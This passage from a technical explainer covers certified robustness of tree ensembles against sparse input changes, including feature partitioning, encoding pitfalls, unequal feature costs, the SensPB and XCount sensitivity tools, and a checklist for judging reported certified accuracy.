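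| Data set | Median certified budget, partitioning / ablation | Accuracy at ablation's best median | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 13 / 10 | 75.0% / 64.7% | 7.3 ms / 5.4 s |
| MNIST | 12 / 10 | 96.1% / 93.1% | 2.9 ms / 0.68 s |
| Weather | 4 / 1 | 85.3% / 75.2% | 0.10 ms / 0.31 s |
| Ames | 3 / 1 | 84.6% / 67.2% | 0.35 ms / 0.38 s |

Partitioning does better on every measure, even though its guarantee is stronger. It is fast because it needs one evaluation per submodel instead of 100,000. On the two tables, however, partitioning used boosted trees while ablation used linear models, because masking generally rules out trees. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that partitioning still had better accuracy and median guarantees when they restricted it to linear submodels. Being able to use trees is also an advantage when working with tabular data.

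Choosing the number of submodels involves the same trade-off as choosing b. On the Weather data with random splits, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 78.9% of predictions against one change with 11 submodels, but only 61.9% with 31. Against three changes, the figures were 58.9% and 52.7%. Eleven submodels cannot certify any prediction against more than five changes, whereas 31 certified 36.8% of predictions against six.

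The choice of groups can matter as much as their number. Giving each submodel pixels spread evenly across the image raised certified accuracy over random groups by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR10 and up to 11.9 on MNIST. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so an even spread gives every submodel rough information about the whole image. On tabular data, hand-designed groups had no consistent advantage over random ones. Any split also loses information that depends on two features together if they are in different groups.

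### When submodels share features

If submodels share features, certification again requires solving a partial set cover problem, as in the earlier work by Hammoudeh and Lowd on tampered training data. The same is true of Feature Partitioned Forests with more than one round, because two features may be in the same group in one round and in different groups in the next, so their sets of trees partly overlap.

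Sharing feature groups among submodels lets the ensemble average over more combinations of features without giving each submodel fewer features. Hammoudeh and Lowd split the features into φT groups and train φT submodels, where φ is a whole number. Each submodel uses φ groups, and each group goes to φ submodels. A submodel still sees about 1/T of the features, but there are φ times as many submodels to train and run.

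To avoid the NP-hard problem, they bound the attacker's effect by adding up the influence of the most influential groups. For a rival class, a group's influence is φ plus the number of its submodels that vote for the winner, minus the number that vote for the rival. This is the fast bound described earlier, with weights of 2, 1 and 0, and it has the same weakness of counting a submodel twice if the attacker changes two of its groups.

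The results on the Weather data with T = 11 are consistent with that weakness. The table gives the share of predictions certified, with the standard deviation over ten trials:

| Features changed | Separate groups | Shared groups, φ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% ± 1.5 | 80.7% ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 58.9% ± 3.6 | 61.9% ± 1.5 |
| 4 | 42.5% ± 4.4 | 44.2% ± 1.9 |
| 5 | 19.4% ± 4.4 | 17.5% ± 1.3 |

Sharing helps a little for small budgets and makes the result depend less on which split is chosen, but it hurts at five changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd suspect that the bound causes this loss, since it is exact for separate groups but only a lower limit for shared ones, and it becomes looser as the budget grows. If they are right, some of the predictions that lost their certificates are in fact safe, and a tighter bound on the covering problem could certify them without retraining. They suggest adapting the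 integer programme from their earlier work to compute such a bound. On images, evenly spread separate groups usually did better than shared random ones and needed a fraction of the computation.

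## Checking what a certificate covers

A certificate for a budget of 3 covers changes to any three columns of a data table. Whether it also covers three false statements by a loan applicant depends on how the table stores the applicant's information. Anyone deciding whether to accept a reported certified accuracy should check this first, because a correct proof may cover less than its budget suggests.

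### Columns and real attributes

People often store a categorical feature as several binary columns, one for each value. If the account types are personal, business and student, a personal account becomes (1, 0, 0) and a business account becomes (0, 1, 0). Switching types changes two columns, so a certificate for one column covers no change of account type. A certificate for b columns covers changes to only ⌊b/2⌋ categorical features.

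Suppose nine trees all classify a personal account correctly, so δ = 5. Trees 7, 8 and 9 each test a numerical feature of their own, and the other six test the account type:

| Change to one column | Trees in its direction set |
|---|---|
| Personal falls from 1 to 0 | 1, 2 |
| Business rises from 0 to 1 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Student rises from 0 to 1 | 5, 6 |

No set contains more than three trees, so the input has a certificate for b = 1. But switching to a business account makes the first two changes at once, so trees 1 to 5 can all be wrong, which is enough to flip the vote.

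To repair this, the certifier replaces the three column sets with one set for each possible switch. The set for business is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the set for student is {1, 2, 5, 6}. Each counts as one change, and the attacker may choose at most one of them. The set for business reaches δ, so the program now correctly withholds the certificate. The proof from the cover construction still works because, if the paths of the original and changed records split at a test on account type, that test must use the column for either the old type or the new one, and the set for that switch includes the trees for both columns.

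Merging the three column sets into one would also be sound, but it would lose some certificates. If tree 3 tested a numerical feature of its own, each switch would cover only four trees, and the input would be safe from any single real change. The merged set would still contain five trees, so it would not certify the input.

An exact solver needs a constraint that keeps exactly one column active. Kantchelian and colleagues use a variable p_i that is 1 when column i is below 0.5. For K columns, the constraint is

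p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1.

With three account types, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ must equal 2, and a personal account starts at p = (0, 1, 1). If each changed column counts as half a change, the total is ½(p₁ + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃)), which simplifies to p₁ under this constraint. The solver therefore only has to check whether the original type's column has dropped to 0.

Varshney and colleagues avoid the problem by storing each category as a single column of integer codes, so that one switch changes one column.

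Numerical columns can also depend on one another. The 30 columns of the breast cancer data describe ten properties of cell nuclei, each by its mean, its standard error and its largest values. A change to one property can alter three columns, so a certificate for b = 3 may cover only one property. In the spam data, 48 of the 57 columns give the percentage of an e-mail's words that match a particular word. Adding a paragraph of harmless text lowers every one of these percentages that isn't already zero, and a certificate for two columns doesn't cover that change. If several columns change together, the certifier can treat them as one feature whose set contains every correct tree that tests any of them on its path.

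### When some features cost more to change

Forging a payslip takes more effort than entering a false age. Kantchelian and colleagues allow for this by giving each feature f a cost α_f and adding up the costs of the features that change. In the cover problem, the attacker then looks for sets that together contain at least δ trees and whose total cost is within a budget B.

The fast bound adds up the b largest sets, which only makes sense when all sets have the same cost. Simple replacements can be unsound. Suppose a forest has 35 trees, all correct, so δ = 18, and the attacker has a budget of 10. Changing feature X costs 6 and affects 13 trees. Changing Y costs 5 and affects ten other trees, and changing Z costs 5 and affects another ten. A program that always picks the most trees per unit of cost takes X, which leaves too little budget for Y or Z. It would certify the input because 13 is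 below 18, although changing Y and Z together is within the budget and affects 20 trees.

The program becomes sound if it also adds the fraction of the next set that fits in the remaining budget. Here that gives 13 + (4/5)·10 = 21, which is at least 18, so the input remains undecided. A table gives a tighter bound. The certifier processes one feature at a time and records, for every number q up to δ, the lowest cost at which the sizes of the chosen sets add up to at least q. The input has a certificate if the lowest cost for δ exceeds B. With 30 features, two directions each and δ = 150, this takes about 9,000 steps. If every feature costs 1, the table gives the same result as the fast bound.

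Unequal costs make additive scores harder to certify, even for stumps. When every change counts as one, the subset sum proof in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* represents an integer s by a chain of s tests on separate features. With unequal costs, a single stump that costs s to change and lowers the score by s can represent the same integer. An attacker with budget B can then lower the score by B only if some of the integers add up to exactly B. Knapsack tables are still fast when the costs are small whole numbers. To get such numbers, the certifier should round costs down, since rounding up underestimates the attacker and can produce false certificates.

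### Values that cannot occur

A certificate against arbitrary changes also covers records that cannot occur, so it is stronger than necessary. Certified accuracy may therefore be lower than it would be against a realistic attacker.

Absurd values of a single feature usually make little difference. Training programs normally place thresholds between values in the data, so an age of −500 falls on the same side of every threshold as the age of the youngest applicants. More of the loss is likely to come from impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and from changes that a particular attacker can't make.

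If the attacker can only raise a feature, the certifier can delete that feature's set S_f⁻. If the feature has a maximum value, S_f⁺ needs to include only the trees whose path has a true test on that feature with a threshold below the maximum. An integer programme can also rule out impossible combinations. These restrictions are safe only if the deployed system rejects any record that violates them before it reaches the model.

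Rare records need different treatment from impossible ones. Varshney and colleagues search for pairs of inputs that reveal a weakness in a model, and an unrestricted search can return unrealistic pairs. On images of handwritten digits, it found two meaningless blobs, one classified as a 3 and the other as an 8. They therefore exclude boxes of the input space that contain no data and favour common feature values. Together, these restrictions reduced the average distance between the examples found and the data from 0.57 to 0.17. The examples are more convincing as a result. However, a certificate with the same restrictions would not cover an unusual but valid record, which an attacker could send.

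Some changes should alter the prediction. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* examined 258 cases in which a small change to a test record changed an ensemble's output. In 35 of them, the nearby training data contained both classes, so a change of output was to be expected. In 137, the nearby data contained only one class, and in the other 86 there was too little nearby data to tell. Sparse changes can be much larger than these, so they may more often justify a different output. An applicant who really pays off a debt may deserve a different answer, but a certificate does not distinguish this change from a false claim of having done so. Some uncertified predictions may therefore be reasonable.

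### Inputs outside the test set

The exhaustive bound certified 87 of the 114 breast cancer test records for three changes, a certified accuracy of 0.763. With so few records, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.83. This range applies only if future records come from the same source as the test set.

A certifier can instead check each record as it arrives, which takes about 3 milliseconds with the fast bound on these forests. The correct class is unknown at that point, so the program builds its sets from the trees that vote for the predicted class. The record may already have been attacked, but if the certificate holds for b changes and the attacker made at most b, the original record is among the inputs it covers, so the attack did not change the prediction. Any one-way limit on changes must be reversed. If an attacker can only raise a feature, the original value may have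 been lower, so the certificate must cover lowering it.

In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) combine checks on individual records with an analysis that needs no data and identifies parts of the input space where the model's predictions don't change under attack. They note that researchers have not settled on one definition of robustness over all inputs.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

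Sensitivity verification can show that no two inputs that differ only in a chosen set of features F get different predictions, so every possible input is safe from changes to F. No useful model can pass this test for each feature separately. Changing one feature at a time can turn any record into any other, so a model that passed would give every record the same class. The test is therefore best suited to features that should not affect the decision or that an attacker can easily control.

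Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. They turn a 3-SAT formula into an ensemble much as Kantchelian and colleagues do, but first add a clause that holds only when a new variable v is true. Switching v then changes the prediction at any assignment that satisfies the original formula. If no such assignment exists, the prediction is always negative and v has no effect.

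Varshney and colleagues extend the hardness result to stumps, again using subset sum. For example, with integers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 8, three stumps each add one of the integers to the score when their features are on. A fourth stump adds −8.5 when a feature v is off and −7.5 when it is on. If the features for 3 and 5 are on and the one for 6 is off, the score is −0.5 with v off and 0.5 with v on, so v changes the prediction. In general, v can change the prediction exactly when some of the integers add up to the target. A simple sort is enough to certify a stump ensemble at one given input, but here the solver must also search over the values of all the other features.

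Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, describes two inputs with yes-or-no variables that record which thresholds each input is below and which nodes it reaches. The two inputs must agree on every feature outside F. The solver looks for a pair in which one input scores high and the other low. It works with whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies the leaf scores by a constant and rounds them, always in the direction that makes a pair easier to find. A proof that no pair exists is therefore valid for the original model, but a pair the solver finds may fall slightly short of the required scores.

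The required scores also affect what a pass means. In the experiments, a model failed only if one input got a probability of at least 65% and the other got at most 35%. A model can therefore pass even if changing the feature moves a prediction from 60% to 40%, which changes the predicted class. Certifying that the predicted class stays the same requires a margin of zero.

SensPB took an average of 16 seconds per feature on a synthetic model with 200 trees and ten features. On a model with 100 deeper trees, trained on particle physics data, it averaged about 20 minutes, and some runs reached the one-hour limit. The later mixed-integer method of Varshney and colleagues was about five times as fast on average in their tests, and it can handle more than two classes. It never timed out on 538 tests with several classes, while the older integer programme timed out on 256 of them. Their abstract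 mentions ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, but among the two-class test models they list, the ones with 800 trees have an average depth of 4 or 5, and the ones of depth 8 have only 60 trees.

### Counting the sensitive regions

A single sensitive pair is enough to fail a model, even if the model is stable almost everywhere else. XCount, which Naik and colleagues published in May 2026, estimates how widespread the sensitivity is. The thresholds divide the input space into regions where the output is constant, and XCount counts the regions from which a limited change to the chosen features can move the score by more than a given amount. In a small example with two trees, two of the nine regions are sensitive.

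XCount splits the problem into pairs of settings for the chosen features and represents each pair as a decision diagram, a compact graph of all the cases. It then samples from the solutions to estimate how many there are without counting overlaps twice. The user sets the permitted error and the chance of exceeding it, which were both 10% in the experiments.

The researchers ran 3,194 benchmark instances from ten data sets, with 10 to 100 trees each and a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory:

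| Method | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact counter | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate counter | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many instances as the next best method, but fewer than half overall. Its success rate fell below 50% for ensembles with more than 400 different tests. A forest of 300 trees with eight leaves each can have up to 2,100 different tests.

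Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With a permitted error of 10%, the estimate would have to be 0.9% or lower to show that a model meets this limit. But XCount gives every region the same weight, however many real applicants fall into it, so 1% of the regions could contain most applicants or none. The experiments also allowed a feature to move past only one threshold and counted large changes in score, whether or not the class changed. A low count under these settings therefore does not show that few records are open to sparse attacks.

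The counts can still help compare models. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles on census data, each with a higher penalty for complexity than the last. The number of sensitive regions tended to fall as the penalty rose, while accuracy hardly changed.

### A checklist for a reported certified accuracy

1. Check the budget and the encoding. Find out how many columns one real change can alter, whether all features cost the same, and which values the proof excludes. The budget must be large enough for the attacker the system will face.

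2. Check that the test is sound for this kind of ensemble. Two errors to look for are putting a tree in only one direction set when its path tests a feature both ways, and using the deficit of a flat vote for a vote of votes. It also helps to run the certifier on every input that a known attack can flip. If it certifies even one of them, the program is faulty.

3. Subtract certified accuracy from accuracy without attack to get the share of inputs left undecided. For the breast cancer forest above, 18 of the 20 undecided records can be attacked, so most of this share was a weakness of the model, not of the test.

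4. Look at accuracy without attack, and compare certified accuracy with the share of the largest class. Calzavara and colleagues give this share as 62.7% for the breast cancer data, 73.0% for wine and 60.6% for spam. A model that always predicts the largest class gets a certified accuracy of about this level for every budget.

5. Compare certified accuracy with accuracy against the best attack found. Accuracy under attack on the test set lies between the two. If the required level is at or below certified accuracy, the model meets it on this test set, and if it is above accuracy against the attack, the model fails. Anything in between needs a tighter bound or exact search. The gap can be wide, as with the partitioned forests that had a certified accuracy of zero against one change more than they were trained for, although most of their predictions were safe.
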